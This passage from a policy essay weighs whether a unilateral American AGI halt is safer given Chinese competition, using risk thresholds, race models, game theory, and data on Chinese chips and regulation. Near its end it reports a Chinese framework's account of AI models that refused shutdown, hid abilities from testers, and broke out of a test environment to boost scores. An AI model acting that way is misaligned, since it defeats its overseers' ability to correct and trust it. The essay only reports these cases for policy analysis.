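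Opponents of a halt also need different evidence for each of the two fears. If they argue that a halt would make a catastrophe more likely, they have to show that the rival is more dangerous than the home country. If they argue that it would lead to foreign dominance, they have to show that being first gives a lasting advantage and say how bad that dominance would be compared with extinction.

### How likely does the rival have to be to finish?

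Let q be the chance that the rival builds AGI after the home country halts. Suppose that if the home country carries on, somebody is certain to build AGI, and the home country has a 0.8 chance of being first. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the home country is first and 20% if the rival is. All of these numbers are invented. The risk from carrying on is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%,

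and the risk from halting is q × 20%. Halting is therefore safer whenever q is below 60%.

People who give the China reply usually assume that q is 100%. If so, halting is more dangerous, since it raises the risk from 12% to 20%. But with these numbers, they have to show that the rival would be more likely than not to succeed in building AGI, not just that it would try.

The general rule is that halting is safer if

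q < 1 − w × (1 − h/r),

where w is the home country's chance of finishing first, h is the risk if it does, and r is the risk if the rival does. Only the ratio of h to r matters. If both risks were a hundred times smaller, the threshold would still be 60%, so people who disagree wildly about the danger of AGI can still agree on this comparison. If the rival is ten times as dangerous as the home country, the threshold falls to 28%. If the home country's risk is nine tenths of the rival's, it rises to 92%.

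When the two risks are equal, halting is safer at any q below 100%, because it creates some chance that nobody builds AGI, whereas somebody certainly will if the home country carries on. If, like Yudkowsky, you expect everyone to die whoever builds superintelligence, a unilateral halt that left China with a 95% chance of finishing would still give humanity a 5% chance of survival it didn't otherwise have.

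These sums cover only catastrophe. To include the rival's dominance, let d be the harm of living under a rival that has built AGI successfully, as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The rival's AGI succeeds 80% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.8 × d from carrying on and q × (0.2 + 0.8 × d) from halting.

| Cost of rival dominance (extinction = 1) | Expected cost of carrying on | Expected cost of halting | Halting is better if q is below |
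|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 × q | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.28 × q | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.40 × q | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 × q | 33% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 × q | 28% |

Bessent's remark about the day after tomorrow, taken literally, belongs in the bottom row, where a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction. Even in that case, halting is better if China has less than a 28% chance of building AGI alone.

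Adding dominance makes the absolute size of the risks matter again. If dominance is a quarter as bad as extinction, reducing the risks of catastrophe from 10% and 20% to 1% and 2% lowers the threshold from 40% to 23%. Dominance also changes the result for equal risks. If both countries' risks are 10%, halting makes catastrophe less likely at any q below 100%, but with dominance at a quarter, it is the better choice overall only if q is below about 45%.

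### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats a world without AGI as no worse than one in which the home country builds it safely. Counting the benefit of success only lowers the threshold from 60% to 58% if success by either country is worth +100 and catastrophe costs −10,000, as in Section 4's first example. If success is worth +4,000, carrying on is better at every q, because a 12% risk of catastrophe is then worth taking whatever the rival does.

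It also ignores how long the rival would take. Even if the rival is certain to finish, it may need several more years, and people could spend those years on safety research, which a halt wouldn't forbid. And q has to include the chance that any other builder succeeds, so an estimate of China's chances alone is too low.

The value of q also depends on what the home country does. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind by using American chips and copying American models. To the extent that this is true, an American halt would also slow China.

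The calculation's most serious simplification is to fix the risks at 10% and 20%, when each probably depends on how hard the two countries are racing. The rival might take more care if it were not racing anyone. If the rival's risk fell from 20% to 12% once the home country stopped, halting would be safer at any q below 100%.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition to build the first AI affects the precautions teams take. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

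If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everybody gets 0. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1, so e is the same as the cost of dominance in the table above.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has now made a disaster more likely by x. It will keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss:

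x × s × e/μ = x/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n).

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and there is an even chance of disaster. Both teams would prefer that both were careful, but neither can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

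| Teams | μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams and when μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is higher. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. Surprisingly, teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

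When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can set its safety as high as 0.6 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Losing gives the second team the same payoff, because there is a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5 to it. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead makes the winner safer, which supports Anthropic's case for a lead.

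The model gives much less support to the rest of the China reply. In it, if one of two teams drops out, as a country would by halting, the other no longer gains anything by cutting corners, so it chooses complete safety.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the model assumes that any team can be as safe as it likes if it is willing to go slowly. It leaves out teams that are careless out of habit or don't know how to make AI safe. The model therefore covers only the danger from racing, and can't show whether a Chinese developer without a rival would be more dangerous than an American one in the same position. And if two or more Chinese companies were left, they would still be racing one another.

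*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster affects every team equally. This is true of extinction, but not of smaller disasters that mostly hurt the country that causes them. Fear of these smaller disasters gives a developer a reason to be careful, which the model omits.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Others think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. In both games, two countries choose at the same time whether to halt or build. The numbers show how good each result is for one country.

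| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 4 |
| You build, the rival halts | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| You halt, the rival builds | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival halts, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Both countries therefore build and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both halted. In the stag hunt, a country does best by doing what its rival does. With the payoffs used here, it should halt if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will.

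The games differ only in whether a country would still want to build AGI after its rival had halted. Section 1's expected-value rule can be used to decide this if the benefit of AGI includes the country's advantage over its rival. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country whose rival has halted should still build if the benefit is more than a ninth of the loss. Which game the countries are playing therefore depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which supporters of a halt say nobody knows. Governments act on the probability they believe, so one that puts the risk at one in a thousand may act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma even if the true risk is 50%.

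In a third case, halting is better even if the rival builds. This happens when the bottom two numbers in the table swap places, and the q calculation tests for it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries for which racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a shared catastrophe, both race. As they come to see the catastrophe as worse, the game becomes one of trust, like the stag hunt, and eventually each prefers to stop regardless of what the other does. In another case, the leader stops because it fears catastrophe while the weaker country races to overtake it, as people who give the China reply expect. Aguirre, a co-author, helps to run the organisation that campaigns for a prohibition.

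*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner gains a large enough advantage, players will race no matter how bad a catastrophe would be. This makes sense if your rival is certain to go ahead and is no more dangerous than you are. You then face the same risk of catastrophe whether you race or not, but racing gives you a chance to win.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which two firms can stop at any moment but can't restart. Further development raises a firm's profits but might destroy everything. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3% but carry a 1% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 4%, it prefers to stop, but only if the rival stops too.

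When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at or before a definite point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

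In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can stop safely if it knows whether its rival has stopped. This doesn't contradict the finding that information is dangerous, because that finding is about knowing how close a rival is, which tempts a team to cut corners.

Fudenberg and Koh quote two company heads whose answers suggest a stag hunt, in which each player would stop if the others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knew that everyone else would stop would carry on and win. But neither man had to act on his answer, because the condition has not been met.

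American officials talk more like players in a prisoner's dilemma. Pringle reports that President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he means it, he has a reason to build even if China stops. A RAND modelling report suggests that countries will keep having an incentive to speed up until they have ways to coordinate, which must rest on a shared knowledge of the dangers. Which game the countries are in matters for policy. In a stag hunt, each side mostly needs to be sure that the other will stop, but in a prisoner's dilemma, being sure that a rival has stopped gives a country more reason to cheat.

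### Does the reply create the race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages developers to skimp on safety and makes cooperation harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country which races also makes its opponents more likely to race. In the stag hunt above, China would halt if it were 60% confident of American restraint. If American speeches about victory reduced that confidence to 40%, China would build, and the speakers would then cite this as proof that they had been right.

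Chinese commentary on the American debate of September 2026 fits this worry. In the state-run Global Times, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes analysts who saw Amodei's call for a slowdown and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium as two ways of holding China back. Amodei had made this reading easy by calling for tighter chip controls on China along with the slowdown. One of the analysts, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but it shows that an American offer of restraint could easily look like a trick.

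Defenders of the reply can say that China didn't need provoking. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes to build up a chip industry years before the American export controls. If Chinese leaders want AGI for their own reasons, a friendlier tone from Washington won't stop them.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the race exists only because Americans talk about it, but making a race worse still adds risk. Suppose a more intense race raises the home country's risk from 10% to 15% and the rival's from 20% to 40%. The overall risk of catastrophe from carrying on is then 20%. If the home country halted, the rival would have nobody to race and would pose a 20% risk only if it finished. Halting would therefore be safer unless the rival was certain to finish.

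### Is the reply more confident about China than about AI?

Critics also object that people who dismiss AI risk as speculative are often certain about the threat from China, although nobody has seen a country win an AGI race either. Bessent is an obvious target of this objection. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in October he criticised AI "alarmism" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

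The charge is only partly fair to him. He was objecting to alarm without solutions, and he seems to think there is something to worry about. In the same interview, he said that AI companies must own their risks and that the United States would propose a system for warning China about AI incidents.

Some of the confidence about China is better founded, because we can predict from comparable cases how it would use a stronger model. Governments have competed over weapons and spied on one another for centuries, and China already uses AI for surveillance and hacking. We have no comparable cases for how a superintelligence would behave. But the full forecast also requires China to build AGI without American competition, keep control of it, and gain so large an advantage that nobody can recover. The last two steps are as unprecedented as anything in the argument for a halt. If each of the three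 steps had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the whole forecast would have a 34% chance.

The objection is strongest against people who doubt that AGI is dangerous but warn that a careless China would cause a catastrophe with it. If they think the danger is too speculative to justify stopping American companies, they can't consistently cite it as a reason to fear China building AGI. They can consistently fear Chinese dominance, but then they have to argue from dominance alone.

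### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

The argument that China would build advanced AI instead depends on the world being safer when the more careful country leads. That is true only if the country uses its lead to be careful. In Scott Alexander's example, the West does this by stopping for nearly two years, and it still finishes first. A country that used that time to build even stronger models would extend its lead without becoming safer.

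In the race model, the winning team automatically uses its lead for safety. But only its lead over the next team counts, whatever country that team is in. An American company that is 18 months ahead of China and one month ahead of another American company has only one month to use. Johnson and Bessent are content to let companies decide for themselves whether to slow down, but a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a domestic competitor.

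A government could solve this by holding all its companies to the same safety tests, so that none fell behind the others. Johnson has some sympathy with this. Two days after warning that regulation would let China overtake, he told reporters that AI needs independent auditors and more openness from developers. But if officials reject any rule that slows American companies down, the United States can never use its lead over China to take the extra care that was supposed to justify that lead.

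Some advantages of leading in AI don't depend on how carefully a country builds it. In a June article on the website of the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), Congressman Brian Mast argues that even a six-day lead matters, because whoever has the better model first can find security holes and close them before an enemy gets the same ability. A unilateral halt would give up this protection against the rival's attacks, but the lead does nothing to reduce the risk that the leading country loses control of its own AI. If that country is no more careful than its rival, the two risks in the q calculation are equal, and a halt makes catastrophe less likely unless the rival is certain to finish.

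## Would China carry on, and how soon could it catch up?

The China reply assumes that Chinese developers would carry on after an American halt and succeed in building AGI. Section 5 used q for the chance that a rival does this. To estimate q, we need to know how far behind China is, how much of its progress comes from following American companies, and whether anyone there is trying to build AGI.

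### How far behind are Chinese models?

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with American models on an index designed to track progress. Kimi scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before, so by this measure Kimi was about three months behind.

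That figure depends on the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open-weight model appeared. Moonshot had already released the model on 23 October, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so the lag at release was about 52 days.

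Raschka's comparison also leaves out Chinese models whose weights are secret. Alibaba launched one, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November and claimed that it rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). A company's claims about its own product are weak evidence, but if Alibaba is right, China is closer than the open-weight figures suggest. But Raschka points out that American companies may have better models that they haven't released.

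Most other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that on hacking skills the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

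### Why the measures disagree

In June, Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

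These figures don't necessarily conflict. The time a gap in scores represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. A six-point gap is three months if the leader gains two points a month, and a year if it gains half a point a month.

Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. A model that gets 97% of questions right and one that gets 94% look almost equal, but the second makes twice as many mistakes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models on tests from the early chatbot era. By December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had nearly tied OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to its 95.5. But three months earlier OpenAI had released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, a much bigger advance than those tests could show.

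Developers can also tune their models to tests whose questions are public, on purpose or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will perform on new tasks.

One of the longest estimates comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He spoke privately to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he put the lag behind the United States at 12 to 18 months and said DeepSeek was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the compute.

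虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, and that some numbers may be wrong because software transcribed the recording. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek said the content was genuine.

### The gap in chips

The gap in compute is far larger. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would do the same amount of calculation.

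Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and has the largest share of the domestic market, though other Chinese companies make them too. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much calculation as Nvidia's B300. The total computing power of Huawei's chips will therefore be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

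Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units visible in satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many chips were inside. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI, in *Huawei Horinger*, expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

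Electricity is a smaller problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap in AI. Power can't replace missing chips, but China could put new chips to work quickly if it got them.

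### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

American export controls limit the quality and number of Huawei's chips. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's supplier. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower type of memory, and the rest use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls began or smuggled in afterwards.

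Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for Huawei to come close to Nvidia's output.

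China has other sources of compute besides its own factories. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign chips rented over the internet, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented compute is the hardest part to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that customers can rent advanced American compute remotely without limit, and that providers don't publish how much goes to China.

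How much compute China had after an American halt would therefore depend heavily on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in one year would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If American companies stopped training new models, Nvidia would lose some business at home and have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. If the United States halted its own developers but allowed those sales, it would be helping China to overtake it.

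### Can China train a leading model on its own chips?

Running a finished model is easier for Huawei's chips than training a new one. Training involves more raw calculation, and thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow machine can hold up the rest. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950DT chips when running a model and eight to ten when training one. The 950DT uses about as much energy as the GB300 for each word it produces, so energy inefficiency is no longer much of an obstacle to running models.

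DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI, the company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. By December 2026, though, DeepSeek was using Huawei's latest chips to serve a substantial share of one model's users, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

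The delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final run took about a month. But LongCat is well short of the frontier. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Huawei 950DT chips could complete a training run on the scale of Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of mid-2026, in about seven weeks. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory do it in five days.

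The final training run may use only a fifth of a project's compute, or less, because developers first try out many ideas on smaller models. Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for much of a year, could support a mostly Chinese-made project on that scale. Export controls make Chinese models slower and more expensive to build, but they no longer prevent developers from building very capable ones.

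### Compute and better methods

Huawei makes a twenty-fifth of the compute that Nvidia does, yet Chinese models are only months behind, largely because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation needed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that improvements of this kind cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the compute could match today's leading models in a little under two years, or sooner if its chip supply were also growing.

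The two kinds of growth aren't independent, however, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Liang told his investors that China's apparent shortage of talent is really a shortage of compute, because its researchers get fewer chances to try things out.

If the United States stopped, China would only need enough compute to build AGI, whereas in a race it has to keep up with a leader whose supply of compute is growing. Epoch AI thinks that, on optimistic assumptions, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a small fraction of Nvidia's output that year, but it is between half and four fifths of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

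### How followers learn from leaders

A developer that is behind can copy published methods. It can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers from scratch. Anthropic wants to stop distillation, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on it among the reasons Chinese companies may fall further behind.

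A follower also benefits from knowing that something is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and didn't publish the training method. 130 days later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. OpenAI had shown that the idea was worth pursuing, so DeepSeek could invest in it without the risk of it leading nowhere.

An American halt would not remove all this help at once. If companies kept selling access to their existing models, Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they caught up. After that, they would have no better models to copy. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep opening up new and more valuable uses. Catching up with today's best models is therefore a different task from surpassing them, and China's record so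 far is mostly evidence about its ability to catch up.

Nobody knows how much Chinese progress would slow down without a leader to follow. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But a follower can easily improve faster than the leader while catching up, so this doesn't show that it could keep up that pace once in front. DeepSeek does publish original methods, though, so it could still make some progress without a leader.

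The table uses invented figures to show why this matters so much. In each case, China starts six months behind, takes six months to catch up with existing American models, and then continues at full, half or quarter speed, where full speed means the present American pace.

| AGI's distance from the American frontier, at the present pace | China at full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
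| 1 year | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 years | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 10 years | 10.5 years | 20.5 years | 40.5 years |

How long a halt would delay AGI depends much more on how fast China could continue than on whether it is three months behind or nine. If China is six months behind and AGI is three years away, the halt delays AGI by six months if China can continue at full speed, and by more than nine years if it can manage only a quarter of that speed.

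A halt could also speed China up. American researchers might move abroad, as Nora Belrose predicted in the 2023 debate, and customers who wanted better models would have to buy Chinese ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether followers keep up depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for further investment. By that reasoning, a halt would give Chinese companies the revenue they now lack.

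### Does China want AGI?

China's official plans are mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. Its main targets are for the use of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it gives no date for building AGI. An earlier plan, from 2017, set a general goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

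In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean AI that is useful for many purposes, so it is hard to tell which the Politburo meant. In the same sentence, the Politburo also called for attention to preventing risks.

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence China is racing to build superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University take the opposite view. In a 2025 report on the city of Wuhan, they and a colleague describe the spread of AI through the physical economy as an alternative route to AGI, in which systems learn from the real world instead of mainly from text. If they are right, a policy like AI Plus is not evidence that China lacks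 interest in AGI.

The distribution of chips supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A government racing to AGI with very few chips would probably concentrate them in one or two projects. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, roughly 1% of what Huawei will make in 2026. There could be a secret project elsewhere, but the company most openly devoted to AGI doesn't seem to be getting the share of chips that a Chinese Manhattan Project would give it.

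Some Chinese companies are much clearer about their aims than the government. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and treats its products as by-products. He turns down other business because he thinks restraint makes success more likely. After agents, he wants to build models that learn continually, and he expects such a model to be able to develop its own successor. Many supporters of a halt worry most about this step, called recursive self-improvement. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence.

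Founders have reasons to talk like this to investors and customers, but Liang has also invested his own money. He put about 20 billion yuan into a funding round of more than 50 billion in June 2026, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出* (林, 2026). A national AI industry fund joined the round, so the Chinese state has at least a small stake in a company whose stated purpose is AGI.

That is enough to make the reply's first premise likely. China would carry on after an American halt if its government let companies like DeepSeek continue, even if the government itself wasn't racing. The halt alone would give it no obvious reason to stop them. The government's aims matter more for the second premise, because if it decided to concentrate the country's chips, money and researchers, China could move much faster than its companies are moving now.

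### What this means for q

Over two years, q is probably low unless AGI was already close when the United States stopped. Chinese developers would spend part of that time catching up and would still be short of chips. But if American companies halted when AGI was a year away, a Chinese company that kept up the present pace could build it within the two years. People who want a halt because AGI is imminent therefore have the most reason to worry about China.

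The uncertainty is greatest over five years. By the end of 2031, Huawei plans to be stacking layers of circuits to make up for its lack of advanced machines, and China may be making far more of its own memory. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, but it wouldn't need to after an American halt. The answer depends mostly on how far away AGI is and how well Chinese researchers do without anyone to follow, and there is little evidence about either.

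Over fifteen years, q is probably high. Export controls might delay Chinese chipmaking for that long, but it would be rash to count on that, and better methods would keep reducing the number of chips needed. The main ways q could stay low are that AGI proves much harder than most developers expect, or that China's government also decides to stop.

In Section 5's first example, a unilateral halt was the safer choice if q was below 60%. The evidence makes it quite plausible that q is below 60% for a two-year halt, but not for a fifteen-year one.

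## Is AI in China less regulated than in the United States?

Section 5's threshold for q depends on how dangerous a Chinese developer would be compared with an American one. People who give the China reply usually think the Chinese developer would be much more dangerous, often because of the generally mistaken belief that Chinese developers face fewer rules. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy the government before launch, which no American company has to do at home. But the Chinese tests mostly cover what the chatbot might say, and supporters of a halt are worried about much worse harms.

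### Chinese law

China has no general AI law yet. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised in July 2026 to speed up work on one, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). It repeated the promise in November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). AI companies already have to follow several narrower sets of rules, mostly from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

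Since March 2022, companies in China have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended this duty to chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or sound. A company that offers such a system to the public must also carry out a security assessment. The system's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the state.

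A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy, but not loss of control. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

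The Interim Measures also have a large gap, because they cover only services for the public in mainland China and exempt anyone who develops or uses AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory could train an AGI and use it internally to design its successor without ever coming under these rules. Publishing a model's weights for foreigners to download probably falls outside them too.

Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated content, with a visible notice where people might mistake it for the real thing and a hidden marker in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) cites labelling as a main reason enforcement became tougher this year. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the regulator penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. The amended Cybersecurity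 Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and monitoring AI's risks, but gives developers no specific new duties.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously in their published documents, but those documents are not binding. On 14 September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

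TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for AI to stay under human control at all times. Many of its concerns are ones an American safety researcher might raise. It warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast it develops or in what direction. It also describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case sounds much like the OpenAI incident of July.

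The same document calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It also lists export controls by "certain countries" as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It proposes studying guidelines on catastrophic risk that everyone could agree on, but it doesn't name a capability at which a developer would have to stop.

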